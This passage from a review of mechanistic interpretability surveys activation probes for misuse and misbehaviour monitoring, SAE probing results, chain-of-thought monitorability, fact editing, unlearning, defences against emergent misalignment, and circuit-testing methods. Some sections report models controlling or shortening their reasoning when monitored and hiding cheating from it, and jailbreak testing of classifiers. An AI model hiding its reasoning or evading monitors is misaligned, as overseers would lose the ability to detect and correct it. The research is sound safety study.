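| System | Cost relative to the earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
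| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Screening in stages with newer, better-optimised models accounts for a factor of 5.4, and the probe accounts for the remaining factor of eight. In the two-stage system without the probe, the first classifier used about 77 percent of the compute and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute reduces the total by a factor of about 4.3, and passing on 5.5 percent of traffic instead of 10 percent reduces it by another factor of 1.8.

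The other improvements are less clearly due to the probe. Refusals fell from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent, but both new systems without a probe refused even less. The lower vulnerability rate is based on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The result suggests that Anthropic saved the money without weakening the defence, but it can't show that the probe made the defence stronger. Nobody in the 1,700 hours of testing found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, so the lack of one here may be partly due to who did the testing.

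Companies have also begun to use probes to watch for misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates it.

### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

These production probes read raw activations. Using SAE features instead seems like it should help them handle unfamiliar inputs, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data, such as all the harmful examples being short.

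Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on more than a hundred classification datasets, on topics from arithmetic to news. They chose conditions in which clean features ought to matter most: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The baselines were ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, such as logistic regression, which is the linear probe described above. SAE probes beat the baselines on some datasets. In a fairer comparison, the team added SAE probes to the ordinary methods and chose the best on validation data, and found no consistent gain over using the ordinary methods alone.

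They also tried to use SAEs to spot accidental correlations and poor-quality data, and to classify passages using many tokens at once. Each use looked promising until they found a simple method that did about as well. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that their early positive results kept disappearing as they improved the baselines. Newer SAE designs reconstructed activations more accurately but didn't make better probes.

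In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task much closer to deployment. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations performed almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the argument for SAEs predicts. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes on the originals, so the SAE was probably discarding some information needed for the task. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs, partly because of these results.

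SAE features also trailed simpler directions at detecting concepts in AxBench. One possible reason is that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Real activations may differ from this artificial data.

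SAEs may still be useful for finding properties that nobody has thought to label. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property it is meant to detect. These are usually available for a known danger, which is why SAEs are at a disadvantage in this kind of monitoring.

### Reading the model's reasoning instead

Most recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it. For hard tasks the text serves as working memory, so a model planning something elaborate may have to write the plan down. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning caught more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. If this continued to work, probes would be less necessary, at least for detecting misbehaviour by the model itself. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025)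 had already called this opportunity "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

In March 2026 the outlook for monitoring models' reasoning was still fairly good. OpenAI asked 13 models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that none of the leading models complied more than 15.4 percent of the time. Such models probably couldn't keep a plan out of their reasoning either. In one small open model, further reinforcement learning (training by reward) reduced the model's control over its reasoning more than tenfold.

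By November OpenAI had become much less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), by a large team at the company, examines two abilities that make written reasoning less revealing. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read. This ability improves as the base model, which has only learned to predict text, gets better at prediction, and some changes of architecture improve it too. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase. The study acknowledges that neither ability directly measures how well a monitor works. But the first grows out of the same progress that makes models more capable, so a developer can't easily avoid it, and the study concludes that models will become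 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of medium-length chains, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor. Astra also wrote less when it knew a monitor was reading. OpenAI still expects its monitors, which see actions as well as reasoning, to catch complex misbehaviour, because Astra did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required. However, it lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

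Outside evidence supports the first part of this explanation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which models built on better text predictors do more without written reasoning. Developers can also cause the damage directly by applying training pressure to the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety card on a small experimental run that did this. The share of cheating solutions that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

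The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less revealing. In models they had not degraded, the same training made text monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe answers. It is not yet known whether the training works on the largest models, or whether it can keep pace with their growing ability to work without written reasoning.

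A probe can in principle detect something the model never writes down, so probes become more attractive as written reasoning becomes less informative. But the success of the Gemini and Claude probes doesn't yet show that probes can make up for that loss. Those probes detect dangerous subject matter, which a person can usually read and label in the conversation. A probe for a model's concealed intentions requires reliable examples of them, which are much harder to obtain.

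### Prediction without explanation

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they support mechanistic interpretability. A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of labelled examples. Google and Anthropic didn't have to identify a circuit or explain how the model recognises a dangerous request, and Anthropic took its probe's training labels from a language-model classifier that reads text. Linear probes are also at least a decade old, and when researchers tried to improve them with SAEs, which did come out of mechanistic interpretability, they mostly failed. On this view, the probes show that activations are useful data even to someone who doesn't know how the model produces them.

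This objection is largely right, but it applies to how people describe the success. The control claim doesn't require an explanation, and an eightfold saving over the best system without a probe is good evidence for that claim.

Defenders of the field can also argue that the probes support the linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe can only add up evidence, so Anthropic's would have failed if detecting danger required combining the model's activations in more complicated ways. Instead it nearly matched a fine-tuned language model. This support is modest, because the probe drew on every layer and because a probe can't show that the model uses what it detects. Google's best probes also weren't linear, since they first passed the activations through a small network.

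The lack of an explanation matters most when conditions change. Google's averaging probe wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of ordinary coding prompts and missed 14 percent of short attacks. There was little sign in these results that it would miss nearly every long attack. The team could explain that failure from the arithmetic of averaging, but it can't explain why its preferred probe misses twice as many disguised attacks as Flash does. Until somebody can, the only way to learn where a probe will fail next is to build harder tests.

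## Does knowing a model's internals help to edit, train or design it?

Steering and probes leave a model's weights unchanged. Experiments only partly support the hope that knowing how a network stores what it has learned would also let people change its weights more precisely than ordinary training does. Knowing where a model stores a fact barely helps in choosing where to edit it, although knowing how the model retrieves the fact can make a deletion last. Methods that use activations during fine-tuning can stop a model from learning unwanted behaviors along with its task, but adding carefully chosen ordinary examples works about as well. The clearest practical gain is again in compute, because probes need far less of it than a large language model does to grade a model's answers during training.

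### How ROME edits a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked which activations carry a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model loses track of which landmark the sentence is about. They then repeat the corrupted run but restore one activation, at one token and layer, to its clean value:

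effect of an activation = P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, so the team proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

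They tested the idea by rewriting weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory in which a key *k*, the neuron activations for a subject, retrieves a value *Wk*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that *k* retrieves *v*:

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

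The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it limits how much the edit changes other memories. For example, if *C* is the identity matrix, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), the old value is (2, 1) and the new value is (−1, 3), the edit adds (−3, 2) to the value retrieved for that key. It adds nothing for the key (0, 1), but a similar landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60 percent of the change, so the model might place that landmark in Paris too.

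In a test of 7,500 false facts, editing GPT-2 XL with ROME almost always made the new answer more probable than the old one, and this held for 96 percent of rewordings. For prompts about similar subjects, the right answer remained more probable in 75 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but lowered that share to 40 percent. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move the weights kept it at 70 percent, but the new fact then carried over to fewer than half of the rewordings.

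This looked like strong support for the control claim, since a theory of how models recall facts had led to a better editor. Meng and colleagues more modestly presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. ROME changes one fact at a time and in only one direction, so editing "the Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

### Does it matter where the fact is?

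Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits worked best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked the connection fact by fact, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J had learned. If tracing shows where to edit, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places near layer 6. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most layers. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to other layers easily overwrote them.

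The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to tracing, because ROME scored above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was hardly any variation among the other layers to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points, in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

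They suggest the reason is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute.

Causal tracing may still be right about where the information is. It also helped Meng and colleagues choose which token to edit, and ROME works better at the last token of the subject than elsewhere. Hase and colleagues refute the inference from where a fact is stored to where to edit it. Their result also weakens ROME as a test of the storage theory. If an edit succeeds at a layer whether or not the fact is there, its success can't confirm the location. The experiments used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

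### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that researchers had been looking for the wrong components to edit. Earlier work suggests that a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. Some MLP layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction stage. An edit there blocks one way of extracting the fact but leaves the fact in the residual stream, so the model might still use it to answer a different question.

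To find the lookup stage, the team trained a probe at every layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly. They fine-tuned only those layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to make the models give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they edited the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, and also fine-tuned the whole model.

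Differences appeared when the team switched to multiple-choice questions. Only the lookup edits still worked to any useful degree, and they beat the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points. The team then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models with lookup edits recovered about 20 percent of the lost knowledge, compared with as much as 63 percent for models with edits guided by causal tracing.

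The advantage was smaller on other tasks, such as changing the sport of every basketball player, where most choices of weights worked about equally well. General facts don't fall into a few categories that a probe can learn, so finding their lookup layers took a more laborious manual analysis. Guo and colleagues also agree with much of the earlier criticism, since edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Still, this is one of the few cases in which explaining the computation, not just having access to activations, led to a better intervention.

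SAEs have a weaker record at removing knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in two small Gemma models. Setting the relevant features to zero was ineffective, so they had to use negative values. Doing this to many features at once had side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got better results than fine-tuning by intervening only on prompts that activate the relevant features strongly enough. Both methods change activations while the model runs and leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch the protection off.

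### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This effect is a convenient test of whether researchers can control what a model learns. A good method should let the model learn to write the flawed code without also learning to give harmful answers to other questions.

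Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. They first look for candidate directions in the activations that might represent an unwanted concept, using either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. They then ablate the chosen directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't reduce its training loss by relying on them.

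Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. In the table, the task score is the share of insecure code, which was 39.9 percent before fine-tuning:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Task score |
|---|---|---|
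| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with SAE directions | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA removed seven eighths of the misalignment but lowered the task score by nine points. CAFT with SAEs removed less than half of the misalignment. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original study rather than a new run, so differences in training may explain part of the gap between CAFT and GRASP.

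GRASP clearly benefits from access to a model's weights, but it doesn't require anybody to interpret a direction in them. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the main direction in which each weight matrix changed. The reasoning is that a malicious tone shared by every example pushes the weights the same way each time, while the varied details of coding push them in many different ways. GRASP then starts again from the original model and removes the part of each training update along that main direction. A human account of the concept didn't help. When the team replaced the main direction with one computed from labelled examples of misaligned answers, misalignment was back up to 3.3 percent after two passes through the data.

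*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) summarises CAFT more favourably, citing a roughly tenfold reduction on two models, but notes that the method needs an SAE, and people to interpret its features, for every new model. The paper's own remedy is to stop fine-tuning early, which needs no access to activations.

### Adding the unwanted trait on purpose

Preventative steering takes the opposite approach to ablation by adding a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Chen and colleagues (2025), who invented the method, compute the vector by difference-in-means, comparing answers a model wrote when instructed to be evil with its helpful ones.

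Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from becoming more evil. Suppose the activations now score 0 along the evil direction, but the model would fit some bad training data best with a score of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the score reaches 3. If the vector already supplies the 3, the model can fit the data without its weights changing in that direction, and the score returns to 0 when the vector is removed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as relieving the model of the need to shift.

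Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. One rival defence was a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from the original model's. Another was inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil in a prompt during training, and is the nearest thing to preventative steering without the vector. The team also mixed in 5 percent of ordinary question-and-answer examples, chosen because misaligned models find the good answers much less likely than an aligned model does. These are averages over the four datasets:

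| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Bad answers on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

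Preventative steering prevented misalignment slightly better than the other methods and kept answers much more coherent than the extra examples did. But it also stopped the model from fully learning the narrow task. That may be welcome when the training data is bad advice, but a company selling fine-tuning needs to know that the model will learn the customer's task. On harmless tasks, the method didn't interfere with learning, and it raised the score on questions in Faroese from 41.6 to 48.8 percent. Computing the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

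Adding an evil vector during training failed badly with reinforcement learning. Training by reward raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school maths from 66 to 91 percent. With a weak evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66 percent, and with a strong one it fell to 38 percent. This is probably because the model writes its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and the vector distorts them. Extra examples and inoculation prompting did no harm. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected examples are the best defence overall. Choosing them requires comparing the probabilities that an aligned model and misaligned ones give to text, but not examining the models' internals.

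A later audit found that preventative steering can change behaviors it was not meant to affect. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to sycophancy and hallucination in three models. Scores on a general knowledge test, the usual evidence that the method is harmless, barely changed. At the strongest setting, the models still showed hallucination at rates between 70 and 95 percent, but their refusals changed drastically. In the largest model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 91 to 6 percent. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusals, and steering may mostly have reversed this. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8 to 12 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

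### Penalising selected features

SAEs did better in *BLOCK-EM* by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), where the researchers tested what each feature did before using it. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a misaligned version of itself and listed the SAE features whose activity had changed most. Then they steered with these features one at a time, to see which could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They kept 20 and fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

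penalty = λ × the sum of max(0, new activity − original activity)²

If a feature's activity rises from 0.5 to 2, it adds 2.25λ to the loss, but if it falls to 0.3, it adds nothing. For features that become weaker in misaligned models, falls in activity are penalized instead of rises.

Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty cut misalignment by 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1 percent. Preventative steering, a KL penalty and inoculation prompting all gave worse trade-offs. Random features and features chosen without the steering tests worked less well or not at all, so the causal testing was worth doing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't compare their method with adding selected ordinary examples, the strongest competing method in the study by Kaczér and colleagues.

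The protection wore off with longer training. Patching in the original model's activations at the penalised layer removed the misalignment, which suggests that the layers up to that point were now encoding it along directions the penalty didn't cover. Penalising a further set of features reduced it again. A developer who relied on the method would have to keep checking for other such directions.

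Most of these defences are still research tools. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that production training does not commonly include preventative steering or KL penalties against emergent misalignment.

### Rewards computed from activations

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in maths. Long factual answers are slower to check because somebody has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained probes to grade such answers for Google's Gemma-3-12B.

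The team first had a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the web and label the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. They trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's activations and another to predict Gemini's labels. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training can't raise its score just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, but the team found little sign of this.

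The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 points came from Gemma making fewer mistakes unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The 58 percent figure also depends on generating 32 corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. Without any reinforcement learning, Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections produced about 31 percent fewer hallucinations, more than half of the full reduction.

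Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Gemma's scores on ten benchmarks of general ability fell by at most two points, and it didn't improve its record simply by making fewer claims. Using the probes to select corrections also worked better than asking Gemma to grade them in words, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. A small language model fine-tuned on Gemini's labels would have been a harder baseline to beat. Gemini also judged the final results, so any mistakes it makes consistently could make the system look better than it is, although the team checked samples by hand.

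As with the misuse monitors at Google and Anthropic, the probes succeed here without anyone explaining how Gemma represents a false claim.

### Has interpretability improved the design of models?

The best evidence that interpretability has influenced architecture involves the induction head, a transformer component that continues repeated patterns. Researchers identified it by studying small transformers, and the ability to continue such patterns soon became a test for rival designs. Many of these designs try to avoid the computation attention requires by compressing everything the model has read into a fixed-size running summary.

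In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested attention-free models on two toy tasks. One required the behaviour of an induction head. The other was associative recall, in which the model reads pairs such as "a 2, b 4" and must answer "4" when it sees "b" again. Existing designs did poorly, so the team built a new layer, H3, that could store a token and compare later tokens with it. Models built with it solved the toy tasks and predicted ordinary text almost as well as a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora and colleagues found that associative recall accounted for 82 percent of the gap in prediction quality between transformers and another family of attention-free models.

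Interpretability deserves some credit for this, since it helped to show which ability the new designs lacked. But the designers used the induction head as a test of behaviour, which they could run without looking inside their own models. Associative recall is also a much older idea than mechanistic interpretability, so they might well have found the same weakness without it.

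## How is a hypothesis about a model's internals tested?

Researchers test an explanation of a model's internals by replacing some of the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The hypothesis-testing claim depends on such explanations, though the successes so far, mostly with probes, seldom required them. Researchers have recovered almost all of the algorithm that one small network uses to do arithmetic. The best-known circuit in a language model accounts for most of the model's performance on its task, but it fails strict statistical tests. The wording of papers also often suggests more than these experiments support.

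### Turning "this head copies names" into a prediction

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object.

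The main measure was the logit difference, which here is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The two names are equally likely when the difference is 0, and "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John" when it is 3.5. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

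At the end of the sentence, three heads in the later layers attended strongly to "Mary", and the team suspected that these heads copied the name to the output. The heads might instead only signal that some name should come next, which would raise the scores of all names equally. If they copy, each name should raise its own score in particular. The team took the model's early representation of a name, passed it through each head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to token scores (logits). For all three heads, the original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

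This calculation shows what the heads can do, but not whether GPT-2 relies on them. To test that, the team replaced what each head sent to the output with what it sent on a similar sentence about three unrelated people. That sentence also calls for a name, so if the rival explanation were right, the logit difference should have changed little, but it dropped sharply.

### Activation patching

The intervention on the name-copying heads is a refined form of activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one head contributes to choosing "Mary":

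1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations. The logit difference is 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John". The logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −3.5.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the one saved from the clean run. The logit difference is −0.7.

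The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.4

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. A negative effect means the head reduces the model's preference for the right answer. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones matter. For larger models, researchers can use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients with only two forward passes and one backward pass (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka).

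The choice of corrupted sentence determines what the experiment measures. Swapping one name keeps the grammar the same, so the patch can restore only information about who did what. Causal tracing, the method behind the ROME fact editor, adds random noise instead. Zhang and Nanda found that the two kinds of corruption identify different heads, and they recommend swapping words because noise may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, because probabilities can miss heads that work against the right answer. If "Mary" already has a probability near zero, a head that lowers it further barely changes it.

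The result also depends on the direction of the patch. If either of two heads can supply the name, restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings back the correct answer, which shows that the head is sufficient in that setting. Corrupting the same head in the clean run leaves the answer correct, which shows that the head is not necessary.

### Tracing a circuit with path patching

When a researcher patches a head's output, every later component receives the new value, so the result can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching changes the head's output only along selected routes.

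Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the answer. They first patched only the direct route from each head to the logits, which identified the three "name mover" heads and two heads that push the other way. They then looked for earlier heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four. After they patched the routes from those four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Further steps back led to the whole circuit:

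| Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | The second "John" | Signal the same repeat by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The end of the sentence | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
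| Name mover | The end of the sentence | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | The end of the sentence | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | The end of the sentence | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Together these heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

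The duplicate token and induction heads could signal a repeat by passing on either the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. To test this, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. When the position information differed, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the repeated name differed but its position was the same, it fell less than 8 percent as much. These heads therefore mainly pass on a position, and the experiment supports a claim about what they do as well as the claim that they matter.

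### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1 percent of the possible combinations of head and position. To see how well it works alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. They then scored the circuit in three ways, using *F* for the average logit difference, *M* for the whole model and *C* for the circuit.

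Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 3.56 − 3.10 = 0.46

The circuit therefore keeps 87 percent of the model's logit difference. But a faithful circuit can leave out something the model uses. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit that contains only one route is perfectly faithful but describes only half of the mechanism. GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over.

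Completeness tests for such omissions by removing the same set of heads, *K*, from both the circuit and the model:

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

In the two-route example, removing the known route takes the circuit to 0 and leaves the model at 3.5, so the incompleteness is 3.5. For the IOI circuit, incompleteness was small when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the set that made it largest, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit is clearly missing something. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

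Minimality asks whether each head *v* is needed:

minimality = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)|

Every head changed the result by at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference. This standard is lenient because the team could choose a different *K* for each head to bring out its effect.

One score isn't enough to test a circuit. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness score of 0.1, closer to perfect than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing one class of heads at a time quickly showed that it was incomplete.

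The circuit also led to a prediction: if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model favored the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) similarly test explanations of newer models by whether they help to predict the effect of editing a prompt. They found that tools for reading activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript.

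The circuit includes only attention heads. Disabling all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task, and the study doesn't explain what they contribute. Researchers still use IOI as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). IOI has become less suitable for testing whether AI agents can discover circuits, because the answer has been published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account by GPT-5 that names the main classes of heads.

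### Testing what each part computes

Faithfulness scores test which components matter, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those components compute. They can also hide how much a simple explanation leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, examined the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer transformer. On this explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find its match. The team listed the paths this explanation requires, fed unrelated text into all the others that pass through the induction heads, and measured how much the loss on each token changed:

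proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the listed paths intact) / (average change with no path through the induction heads intact)

The standard explanation scored only 28 percent. Adding paths through which other first-layer heads pass on the current token raised the score to 49 percent. The score for the part about marking the preceding token hardly improved, which suggests that the induction heads also use earlier words.

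In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced a stricter test, *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers must state what each important activation represents, and the method then makes every replacement that their hypothesis allows. Suppose a model judges whether either of two numbers is greater than 3, and a researcher thinks activation A represents whether the first number is. For the input (5, 6), the researcher can replace A with its value on (8, 0), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If A instead represents whether the first number is greater than 6, this replacement changes its meaning and the model starts to make mistakes. The method makes all such replacements at once, at random, working back from the output to the input. It takes the new values from real inputs because zeros and averages can put the model in an unnatural state.

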